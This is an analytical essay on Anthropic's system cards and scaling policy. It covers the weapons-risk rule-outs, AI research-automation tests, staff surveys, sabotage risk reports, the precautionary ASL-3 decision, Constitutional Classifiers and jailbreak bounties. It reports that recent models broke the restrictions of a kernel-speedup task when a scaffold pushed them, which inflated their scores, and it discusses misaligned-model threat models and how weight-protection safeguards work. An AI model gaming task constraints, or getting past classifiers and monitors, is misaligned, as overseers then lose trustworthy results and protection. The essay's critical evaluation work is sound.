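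The American institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is more prominent in later cards. The Opus 4 card described its work in a short section on third parties. The Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 cards list red-teaming with CAISI among the biological results for ASL-4, beside the work of Anthropic's other experts. The Opus 4.5 card describes the British institute's testing in a different chapter, outside the evaluations that the policy requires.

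Government testers may know things about real weapons programmes that no contractor does, and unlike hired experts, they don't depend on Anthropic for fees. They still need Anthropic to give them access to unreleased models, however, and readers benefit from their independence only when their conclusions are public.

### Weaknesses that ruled out CB-2

In the 2026 cards, Anthropic relied on expert judgement to decide whether a model had reached CB-2, the threshold for help with novel weapons. High automated scores no longer distinguished the models, so Anthropic based its argument on what the models still did badly. According to *CB Threat Models*, a second-hand summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, the model misjudged how complex an experiment should be, preferred elaborate plans to practical ones, was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones, and struggled with problems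 that needed a new approach. In the trial built around a catastrophic biology scenario, the expert graders found no plan that both depended heavily on the model's contribution and looked credibly executable.

Anthropic cited similar weaknesses in later cards. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, it pointed to that model's over-engineering and unproductive checking of its own work. He notes that Opus 5 looked marginally better than Claude Mythos 5 on virology, and asks why Claude Fable 5 needs stronger biological classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous requests) if Opus 5 can do without them. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* says the determination for that model rested mostly on its poor strategic judgement, lack of expert-level ideas and badly calibrated technical guidance. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that the model had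 not improved on several of the weaknesses it considered "disqualifying for CB-2" in Mythos 5.1, but still gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.

This is a rule-out argument with a weakness in place of a low score:

1. A model that could replace rare experts would be able to tell which plans are workable.
2. This model can't do so reliably.
3. So this model can't replace rare experts.

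The first premise is convincing because Anthropic now defines CB-2 in terms of replacing scarce expertise. The older CBRN-4 threshold depended on whether a model would substantially help a state programme that already had expert teams. A model's bad judgement would have mattered less under that threshold, because the team could supply the judgement and use the model for its knowledge. The experts' finding of bad judgement is therefore stronger evidence that a model falls short of CB-2 than it would have been for CBRN-4.

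The second premise depends on how persistent the weakness is. If a model over-engineers only until someone asks for the simplest plan that would work, the weakness is a failure of elicitation, and a competent attacker would overcome it with a one-sentence request. A weakness that persists through days of questioning by specialists is good evidence of a real limit. Red-teaming is the best method in the system cards for telling these apart, but a list of weaknesses doesn't show which kind they are.

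Anthropic also did not say in that summary how many of the weaknesses must disappear before a model counts as having reached CB-2. It wrote that Opus 5.5 had not improved on "several" of them, so the model may have improved on others.

### How much weight a few experts can bear

The review of Mythos 5.1 agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but estimates that the decisive evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons, which is a small group for a judgement about catastrophic risk.

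As a hypothetical example, suppose a model gives dangerous help on 5% of the topics an expert might raise. An expert who tries 20 random topics has a 0.95^20 ≈ 36% chance of missing all the dangerous ones. If five experts each try 20 random topics, the chance that all five miss them is 0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%. Adding experts helps less if they trained in the same field and ask about the same things.

Experts can also share a mistaken belief. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined individual can master difficult chemistry. It doesn't show that he could have produced a virus, which few novices managed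 in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Still, an expert who thinks hands-on skill is the main barrier will judge the same model answers less dangerous than one who doesn't. Unless readers know the assessors' views on this, they can't tell how much of a reassuring verdict comes from the model's answers.

Anthropic pays many of these specialists, which gives them some reason to avoid unwelcome findings. The Claude 4 results are mildly reassuring on this point, because Deloitte's findings about Opus 4 were unwelcome in that they added to the case for stricter safeguards.

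Larger samples require more testers with access to models that don't refuse, and giving them that access is risky. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking of dangerous biological content and the logging of flagged traffic. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Anthropic also acknowledged that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and a red-teaming role would have been enough to gain access to the unfiltered models.

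Time also limits expert assessments. The review of Mythos 5.1 warns that evaluations that need days of expert attention may become impractical or outdated as models improve faster, and it urges developers to build new automated tests of the hardest steps.

### What Anthropic withholds

The sensitive results that Anthropic keeps secret are what it calls an information hazard, knowledge that could cause harm simply by existing or becoming public. This is a good reason to withhold red-teaming details. An attacker could learn where to use Opus 4 from a list of the steps where it helped most, and which answers to distrust from a list of its critical errors. The outside testers who receive the complete assessment can at least compare Anthropic's public summary with the evidence.

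Anthropic could publish other facts that would help readers without helping an attacker. It gave the length of Deloitte's exercise but not how many people took part, how far they agreed, or whether they thought each model needed ASL-3 safeguards. It could also announce in advance what kind of answer would lead it to strengthen the safeguards. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues more broadly that results other than benchmark scores come with too little information for anyone to know what the performance corresponds to. By Epoch AI's count, benchmarks made up only about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations.

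SecureBio, which built several of Anthropic's automated biology tests, already publishes its own results where the details are less dangerous. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models respond to 542 biology prompts written by specialists. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. The score measures safeguards rather than dangerous ability, but the rise shows that a model's behaviour can change after its system card is published.

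Reviewers can also publish a verdict while keeping the evidence secret. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. The review of Mythos 5.1 calls for the same kind of check on weapons, and cites a SecureBio report on one of Anthropic's Risk Reports as a model. Anthropic had given third parties a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess other risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks. In the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card later that month, Anthropic cited external testing to support its finding on AI research but not its finding on weapons.

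## Evidence on whether Claude can automate AI research

Anthropic has to use safer substitutes to test whether Claude can help with weapons, but it can observe AI research directly because its staff do it every day with Claude's help. In May 2025, Anthropic had fairly good evidence on whether Claude Opus 4 had reached AI R&D-4, the threshold for fully automating the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. By November, Claude had become too capable for most of the tests to be informative, so Anthropic turned first to its employees' opinions and later to estimates of how fast its research was moving.

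### Why the threshold exists

In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic gives two reasons to worry about models that can automate AI research. AI progress could become so fast that current methods of assessing and reducing risk no longer work. The ability would also be an early sign that models can carry out other long projects alone. Such models would be more dangerous if their goals were misaligned, and they would also make anyone with an unusual amount of computing power to run them more dangerous. Anthropic says there is no "bright line" at which these risks begin, but expects them to be very high by default at AI R&D-5, the threshold for dramatically faster progress.

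The checkpoint below these thresholds, software tasks that take two to eight hours, was meant as an early way to rule out models that couldn't reach them. A researcher's projects last for weeks, so a model that can't reliably finish a few hours of programming can't do a researcher's job.

### The Claude 4 results

One of Anthropic's two tests for the checkpoint used SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real bug reports from Python projects. The model has to write a fix that passes automatic checks. Anthropic picked the 42 valid problems that should take a person more than an hour and set the threshold at solving over half, averaged across ten runs. Opus 4 solved 16.6 (40%) and Sonnet 4 solved 15.4 (37%). Some of these problems are shorter than the two hours in the checkpoint, so failing them is stronger evidence of inability than failing longer ones would be.

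The other test was the deduplication task from METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems work on their own. An attempt succeeded if it scored at least 80% on F1, a measure that rises as more near-duplicate lines are found and falls with false alarms. Anthropic's limit was success in 20% of attempts. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 (33%) and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29 (28%), and Anthropic retired the test. That left only one test of the checkpoint, so Anthropic described its harder research tests as "load-bearing" for the lower level as well.

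Those harder tests form two suites. The first has six machine learning and programming tasks, most of which have expert solutions for comparison. The table also includes the Claude Opus 4.5 results, which Anthropic published six months later with estimates of how long most of the tasks would take a person.

| Task | Threshold | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code (kernels), hard version | 100 times faster | 73 times | 252 times | 1 to 8 hours |
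| Forecasting a time series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 6.15 | 5.71 | not given |
| Building software that makes a weaker model better at a text-based task | Above 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.975 | 8 hours |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 3.0 times | 16.5 times | 4 to 8 hours |
| Training a four-legged robot to move | 1 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 4 hours |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language, advanced tests | 90% passed | 9% | 69% | 40 hours |

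(Anthropic reports the best run for some tasks and an average for others, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.)

Opus 4 met the thresholds on easier versions of the kernel and forecasting tasks. One of its runs on the robot task also passed, though most fell well short. Opus 4 missed the remaining thresholds. Sonnet 4, the weaker model overall, beat it on the text-based task and the advanced compiler tests, so a model's score on any single task in this suite is weak evidence of its general research ability.

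Anthropic adapted the second suite from training materials for alignment research and smaller versions of projects its researchers had done. It reasoned that a model unable to do most of these tasks would fall short of what it expects from an entry-level researcher, and it treated a weighted average below 0.6 as ruling out that level of ability. Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365, both lower than the older Sonnet 3.7, which scored 0.440.

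Poor elicitation may partly explain why the Claude 4 models scored lower than Sonnet 3.7, a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the prompts and configuration mainly for Sonnet 3.7, so the Claude 4 models' true scores were probably higher. But Opus 4's score would have had to rise by about 70% to reach 0.6, and even Sonnet 3.7 scored well below that.

Finally, four members of the technical staff each spent more than two hours trying Opus 4 on their own research tasks. Anthropic asked them how much more productive the model made them and whether it could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. To rule out the threshold, Anthropic required that fewer than half say it could and that the median productivity boost be less than threefold. None of the four said the model could completely automate a junior researcher.

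Four people is a very small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random from staff, a result of zero out of four would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 53% of all staff believing the model could replace a junior researcher (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05). The limit of one half is also lenient for ruling out the capability, because a model would still pass if 40% of informed colleagues thought it could replace a junior researcher. These faults hardly mattered for Opus 4, because it scored far below the threshold on the second suite and on several tasks in the first, and the staff's impressions agreed with the scores.

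### From benchmarks to staff surveys

Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on the second suite, just above the threshold. It also passed most of the thresholds in the first suite, and Anthropic concluded that those tests were saturated or nearly saturated. Its clearest remaining failure was on the advanced part of the compiler task, which would take a person about a working week.

The model still fell short of the checkpoint on the bug-fixing problems, even though they were supposed to be the easiest tests. It solved 21 of 45 (Anthropic had added three problems to the set). Missing the checkpoint is enough for a rule-out, so Anthropic could have tried to rely on this result, but it sensibly did not. If a model can do research tasks that take an expert eight hours but fails at shorter repairs, the remaining repairs are probably measuring something other than how long a task the model can handle.

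Some of the increases in scores did not reflect real progress. Earlier cards had included two versions of the kernel task that restricted which changes the model could make. Anthropic found that its scaffold, which repeatedly urges the model to look for further improvements, often led recent models to break those restrictions, and the scoring did not penalize them for it. Anthropic dropped both versions and kept the unrestricted one. Inflated scores are a smaller problem in a rule-out than deflated ones, because they can only make a safe model look dangerous. But by this point the rule-out had already formally failed, so Anthropic needed other evidence.

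Anthropic's main argument was that the tests cover short tasks a junior researcher might meet in a day, whereas AI R&D-4 concerns the whole job. Anthropic expected Opus 4.5 to struggle to stay coherent over several weeks, investigate problems as a colleague would, and judge what mattered in a wider situation. This is consistent with Anthropic's position from the start that failing the second suite would be strong evidence that a model had not reached the threshold, while passing it would only call for closer scrutiny.

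The closer scrutiny consisted of a larger survey of 18 technical staff, recruited mainly from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, the tool through which Claude works on a programmer's files. None believed that Opus 4.5 could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering role, though two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. Respondents consistently said that it did well on clearly specified tasks but lacked a human colleague's grasp of the overall goal.

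The productivity answers are harder to interpret. The median reported gain was 100%, or a factor of 2, which is below the limit of 3. The mean was 220%, or a factor of 3.2, so a few people reported very large gains. Most respondents would rather have given up Opus 4.5 than Claude Code, and Anthropic took this to mean that the tool contributed more to the gains than the model did. If so, better software alone could bring a model closer to the threshold after Anthropic has finished testing it.

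Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level role. Some of the 16 survey respondents initially thought it already could, given sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tools. After following up with them, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model could do so with current or near-future scaffolding.

Following up only with respondents who answered yes can only lower the number of yes answers. Asking them what they meant was reasonable, since "could it replace a junior researcher?" is a vague question. But people who answered no may also have misread it, and Anthropic could have checked by asking a few of them the same follow-up. The respondents also worked for the company that wanted to release the model, although they knew the job better than any outsider would.

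On 10 February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged on its policy page that confidently ruling out AI R&D-4 was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Mowshowitz agreed that ASL-3 was the right standard for Opus 4.6 but argued that the process for reaching such decisions was breaking down. By then, Anthropic was relying on judgements for which it had set almost no limits in advance. Anthropic did not reply directly to Mowshowitz on its policy page, but it had already begun to reduce how much depended on these judgements.

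### The sabotage risk reports

Anthropic already gave its strongest models the ASL-3 security that the AI R&D-4 threshold requires. If it also wrote the required case about misaligned goals, it would comply with the policy whether or not a model had crossed that threshold.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had published a pilot version in October 2025, as practice for obligations that Anthropic might face later. Their report covers the models in use that summer. They estimated the chance that a model, acting on its own misaligned goals, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and judged that risk to be very low but not fully negligible. They did not assess whether a model could do a researcher's job. They released the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR.

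A month later, in the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic committed to writing such a report for every future frontier model that "clearly" exceeded Opus 4.5. It said it no longer expected to rely on its AI R&D-4 tests, because it could follow its policy without making difficult judgments about borderline cases. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, took this to mean that Anthropic would in effect treat future models as ASL-4 for autonomy. That is right if "ASL-4" means the AI R&D-4 threshold, as it did in Anthropic's older usage, but that threshold required only ASL-3 security.

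The commitment did not cover Opus 4.5. Anthropic did a preliminary alignment audit of the model, found less misaligned behaviour than in any other recent frontier model, and said it strongly believed it could make at least as good a case as it had for Opus 4. Anthropic therefore released the first model to reach the rule-out scores without a clear rule-out or a finished report. It published a report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, a few days after releasing that model.

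Writing the report even when it is unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold is a good response to that uncertainty. It removes the company's incentive to keep finding reasons why its model falls just short, much as Anthropic's precautionary use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 did with the weapons threshold. It also prepares the company for when the model has clearly crossed it.

However, the report's case against sabotage covers only part of the danger. A model with no hidden goals could still speed up research until safety work fell behind. Deciding whether a new model "clearly" exceeds Opus 4.5 also requires some judgement, although this should rarely be difficult for frontier models.

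### Measuring acceleration

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it made misaligned models a separate threat model from automated AI research. The new threat model covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that can act independently and conceal what they do. Anthropic considers this threat model applicable to Claude Mythos 5.1 and some earlier models, so it no longer waits for a model to reach a research threshold before writing arguments about misalignment.

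The new threshold for automated research covers models that can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. It is closer to the old AI R&D-5 threshold than to AI R&D-4. A model could do the entire job of an entry-level researcher without reaching the new threshold, if the team's progress were still limited by how fast its senior researchers work.

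Version 3.0 described the acceleration as two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, happening in one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities as a whole advance twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified the first meaning and said this did not significantly alter the policy.

Whether the threshold means doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate of progress matters a great deal, because half the people surveyed about Opus 4.5 had already reported doubling their productivity. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which does not double when researchers write code faster. Suppose, as an invented example, that progress grows with the square root of researchers' output when computing power is fixed. Doubling productivity would then speed up progress by a factor of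 √2 ≈ 1.4, and doubling the rate of progress would require quadrupling productivity. Anthropic's reading, which is about progress, is better if the concern is that capabilities will advance faster than safety measures, but it also makes the threshold much harder to reach.

Anthropic revised the threshold again in version 3.4. SiliconANGLE quotes the Risk Report of August 2026 as placing the concern at a doubling of the pace of progress "beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic looks for a sustained twofold acceleration that is attributable to AI. Each of these words requires a judgement:

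- **Sustained.** A few fast months may be chance, so Anthropic has to wait before it can be sure. If it needs six months of data and progress has in fact doubled, a year's worth of progress at the old rate will have happened by then.
- **Attributable to AI.** Progress may also speed up because the company buys more chips or hires more people. To separate these causes, Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have moved without Claude.
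- **Twofold.** A doubling needs a baseline, and researchers have used AI tools for years, so there is no obvious date at which the unaccelerated rate ended.

One source of evidence is the trend in the models' abilities. In its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. A steeper rise in scores over time means that progress has accelerated, but doesn't show why. The Mythos 5.1 card includes a similar trajectory, along with internal measures of research speed and a list of ways the model falls short of human researchers.

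A measure of the company's pace has a clear advantage over a test of a single model because it can also capture the effect of models that Anthropic never releases. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than the company's best Mythos model. Such a model may never get a system card.

### The findings since April 2026

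Anthropic's August Risk Report, which covers the company's models up to 15 July, including Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, concluded that the company had not reached the threshold. SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic as "less confident in this assessment" than before. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's research had become significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and its clearest evaluations had saturated, so they could no longer be used to measure gains in capability. This was a weaker position than Anthropic had with Opus 4, because the same conclusion now depended on an estimate of a speed-up that Anthropic agreed was large.

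In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic likewise placed the model below its threshold for dramatic acceleration. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September and, as with Mythos 5, gave two reasons. It had seen no sustained doubling of its pace attributable to AI, and the model was not close to substituting for Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones".

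The second reason depends on weaknesses that may not last. Mowshowitz doubts that the shortcomings Anthropic listed for Opus 5 would persist under good elicitation. Comparing Claude with senior staff also makes it easier to conclude that Claude falls short than it was in 2025, when Anthropic asked whether Claude could replace a junior researcher. A model that is "not close to senior researchers" could still replace a junior one.

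Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5.1's ability to accelerate the company's research was in line with current trends. This is reassuring only if the trend itself is reassuring. If earlier Claude models helped steepen the trend, successive models could gradually cross the threshold while each stayed in line with it. Testing whether the rate of progress has doubled avoids this problem, as long as Anthropic always compares against the rate before AI began to help.

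METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic described METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment. The agreement carries some weight because METR had already criticized the company's reasoning on automated research in the February Risk Report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. But an outside tester can measure how a model performs on tasks much more easily than how quickly a company's research is advancing, so METR's findings are better evidence about whether Mythos 5.1 could replace researchers than about whether Anthropic's progress had doubled.

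### When Claude leads a quarter of the research

Other figures from Anthropic make the threshold look much closer. In June 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's software. In September, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make these ratings.

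Claude can lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace. Suppose that people do the other 74% exactly as fast as before and that Claude's share costs them no time at all. The company then gets through 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as much work. In reality the figure for this share alone is probably lower, because people supervise what Claude leads, and some of it may be work that nobody would have bothered to do otherwise. Claude also helps with the remaining 74%, though, and if it made people about 1.5 times as fast there, total output would double:

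1.48 / 0.74 = 2

Even if research output doubled, the pace of progress might not double, because more output doesn't bring more computing power for experiments. The share of merged code that Claude writes is even less informative, since writing code is only one part of research and much of the code a company merges has nothing to do with research.

Anthropic's two claims are compatible, but the second suggests that the first may not hold for long. On the same simple assumptions, a share of 50% would double output even if Claude helped in no other way, and the share had risen by about 25 percentage points in six months. Zinner reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing of 10 November 2026, which would fit that trend. If the report is right, Anthropic filed the declaration only ten weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, in which it still called the risk from automated research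 low.

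## The precautionary ASL-3 decision for Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic had made this plan before it finished testing the model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's report on the decision, traces the plan to the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. That model was far enough below CBRN-3, the threshold for helping people with basic training make CBRN weapons, to stay at ASL-2. But it had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold soon. It therefore decided to put its next frontier model under stronger protection even if it had not yet shown the need. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before they became compulsory and to start correcting their faults early.

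The tests of Opus 4 did not rule out the need for ASL-3. Anthropic consulted outside experts on the final results, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision to apply ASL-3. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic called this a "precautionary, provisional action" and said it had not determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold.

Planning for ASL-3 in advance weakened the usual incentive to read borderline results favourably. Once the safeguards were ready, a worrying result on CBRN-3 would not have delayed the release. But outsiders can also learn less from the decision, because Anthropic would probably have used ASL-3 for Opus 4 even if the results had been less worrying.

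### Weighing the evidence

Anthropic published no formula for combining its results on CBRN-3. The table shows which way each result pointed and what Anthropic made of it.

| Evidence on Opus 4 | Direction | Anthropic's view |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial | Up | Too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3 |
| Deloitte's red-teaming | Mostly up | Substantially more risk in parts of the route to a weapon, but critical errors remained |
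| Long-form virology tasks | Up | Greater concern |
| VCT (virology troubleshooting) | Up | Discounted as saturated |
| LAB-Bench | Mixed | Human level on three of four sets, so below the threshold |
| Weapons-knowledge questions | Down | Well below the threshold, but unreliable marking |
| DNA screening evasion | Down | No complete success |

Anthropic discounted both a high score on VCT and a low score on the weapons-knowledge questions. The deciding results came from long tasks and from people working with the model over several days. This fits Anthropic's view that an attacker would need help through many difficult steps rather than a single answer.

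A strict rule-out needs only one missing skill, provided that every route to the harm requires it. Opus 4 never designed DNA that would both assemble and evade screening, and every participant in the planning trial made at least one critical error. Neither fact would have been enough for a rule-out. Anthropic described DNA screening as still becoming routine among suppliers, so an attacker might find one that did not screen. The participants made their errors in a two-day trial, but Anthropic defines CBRN-3 in its policy by what an attacker could achieve with funding and up to a year, which leaves much more time to discover that a plan is wrong.

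The case for ruling the capability in was no stronger than the case for ruling it out. Opus 4 passed a rule-in threshold on only one of the two virology tasks, and its result in the planning trial was within the acceptable limit. Anthropic therefore reasonably concluded that it could not tell whether the model had the capability.

### Obligation or choice

Anthropic's policy appears to have required ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as soon as the company failed to rule out the need for them, although "precautionary" suggests that Anthropic did more than it had to. The policy puts the burden of proof on the company, and its glossary describes ASL-3 as safeguards "required when a model cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate".

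The announcement of the decision supports both readings. In the background section, Anthropic wrote that it is "required" to raise its safeguards unless it has determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. A few paragraphs later, it wrote that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" and use a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. A footnote in the policy also says that Anthropic may "choose" the stronger safeguards when it can't rule out the risk.

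Separating the two stages of the decision resolves much of the conflict. After Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic chose to prepare ASL-3 for a model it had yet to test, which the policy did not require. After the tests of Opus 4, the policy did not allow Anthropic to release the model under ASL-2, because Anthropic was still unsure whether the model's abilities made ASL-3 necessary. "Precautionary" describes the reason for this rule well, but it makes following the rule sound voluntary.

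The difference has practical consequences:

- **Removing the safeguards.** A company can withdraw a voluntary measure when it likes. In the announcement, Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not surpassed the threshold. The policy sets a stricter condition, because a model must be *sufficiently below* the threshold to return to ASL-2. A model just under it would meet the condition in the announcement but not the one in the policy.
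- **Telling the government.** Anthropic promises in the policy to notify a relevant US government body if a model requires more than ASL-2. If ASL-3 was a free choice for Opus 4, that promise did not apply.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that when the company can't rule out the risk of helping a novice terrorist, "we want to bias towards caution" (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). He said Anthropic was not claiming to know the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

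Other remarks in the same interview sounded more alarming. Kaplan said that Anthropic's modelling suggested it might be possible to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. He also said that people in the trials performed at a "significantly greater" level with Opus 4 than with Google or earlier models. This does not show that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3, the ability to "significantly" help people with basic training, because Anthropic had tied significant added risk in the trial to a much larger gain than the one it measured.

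The press coverage shows how easily "treated as having reached" can be shortened to "reached". Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on launch day, describes Opus 4 in its subtitle as a model Anthropic "classified as risky" and later refers to the model "reaching ASL-3". It also correctly reports that Anthropic had not decided whether the model needed ASL-3. Anthropic's earlier habit of calling the models themselves ASL-2 or ASL-3 made this confusion likely and complicated the dispute over ASL-4.

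### What the decision changed

The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of Constitutional Classifiers, language models that monitor users' prompts and Claude's answers and block dangerous exchanges as they happen. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses into prohibited, clearly permissible, and permissible but close to the threat, then generated artificial examples of each. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although CBRN-3 also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Slower classifiers check traffic afterwards for jailbreaks that the first set missed. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need can obtain exemptions.

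Anthropic also pays outsiders who find universal jailbreaks. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists rewards of $1,500 to $26,000. According to Perrigo, outsiders in the programme had found one universal jailbreak by launch, and Anthropic had fixed it and paid the finder $25,000.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. An employee who needs the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out at the limited speed, which gives Anthropic a chance to notice.

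The best evidence for the classifiers came from a public contest. Of 339 people who got past an earlier version of the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, only four got answers to all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. But the classifiers Anthropic deployed were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic acknowledged they might be less robust.

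Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. It considered this tolerable because it expected an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and because jailbreaks tend to make the answers worse. The argument is weaker against someone who can wait for a jailbreak, get a detailed plan in a day and carry it out without further help. Anthropic said it could not be confident about how likely that was, and gave lower assurance against that kind of attack.

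### The cost of a false alarm

Treating uncertainty as a reason for stronger safeguards is sensible only if unnecessary safeguards are fairly cheap. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *L* the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model under ASL-2, *r* the share of that loss that ASL-3 would prevent, and *c* the cost of ASL-3. The stronger safeguards are worth their cost if

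p × r × L > c, or p > c / (r × L)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss from a dangerous model is 1,000 units and ASL-3 would prevent 80% of it. If the burden of implementing ASL-3 is 20 units, it is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds 2.5%. If the burden is 200 units, the probability must exceed 25%. Evidence that puts the probability at 10% would therefore justify ASL-3 at a burden of 20 units but not at 200.

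Anthropic's policy includes no such calculation, and the obligation to upgrade applies whatever the cost. But cost influenced how Anthropic interpreted the standard it had to meet. In the safeguards report, it acknowledged that one could read "robust to persistent attempts" as requiring protection against every path to harm. It chose to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths, partly because stricter measures could have costs disproportionate to their benefits. Kaplan similarly told TIME that Anthropic was trying to block help only with the most destructive biological weapons, such as those that could cause a pandemic.

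Much of the burden falls on people with harmless questions. After Anthropic retrained classifiers to resist known jailbreaks, successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer such questions, so most users would notice little, but a biologist might find the model much less useful. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep false alarms rare. "We really don't want to impact customers," Kaplan said while the company was finishing the safeguards.

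Making the classifiers narrower lowers *c* but may also lower *r*, because attackers have more room to phrase a dangerous request as a harmless one. A low *c* alone therefore does not make a precaution good. The trade-off seems reasonable here because the classifiers target the outcomes with by far the largest losses.

A false alarm can also damage credibility. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said it had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act. But it remained unsure whether its models had crossed one, so its case was weak. The precautionary rule was much easier to follow for Opus 4 than it would have been one level up. Anthropic said it had implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost, but that the safeguards it had envisaged for higher levels might be impossible without collective action.

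### The dispute over ASL-4

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete accused the company of abandoning this promise by releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3 when its policy at the time did not say what ASL-4 involved. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that ASLs had referred to safeguards since October 2024. After publication, Anthropic added that the policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. In an online discussion, an Anthropic employee also called the accusation false, saying that the policy specified the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 thresholds and that the company had tested Opus 4 for both before release.

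The two sides were partly talking about different things, because "defining ASL-4" can mean stating which abilities would trigger it, designing the tests for those abilities, or specifying the safeguards.

| Part of ASL-4 | Position when Anthropic released Opus 4 |
|---|---|
| Thresholds | CBRN-4 defined since 31 March 2025; AI R&D-4 also defined, though it requires only ASL-3 security |
| Tests | Anthropic had run tests for both, but called its work on the CBRN-4 threat "still preliminary" |
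| Safeguards | Contents not yet specified |

The employee was right that Anthropic had not dropped the higher thresholds, but the original promise was more specific. According to Obsolete, Anthropic had promised to define both the thresholds and "warning sign evaluations" before training ASL-3 models, and the new policy contained no such evaluations. Running some tests before release is different from defining them before training, when nobody knows how the model will score. The creative biology test for CBRN-4 also had no clear pass mark.

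The release of Opus 4 did not breach the policy in force at the time, because Anthropic had withdrawn the promise on 31 March, less than eight weeks earlier, and said so in the changelog attached to the policy. Without that change, Anthropic would have had to keep the promise, even though Opus 4 had never been shown to be an ASL-3 model. If Anthropic must act as though a model had crossed a threshold, any duty that depends on crossing it should apply too.

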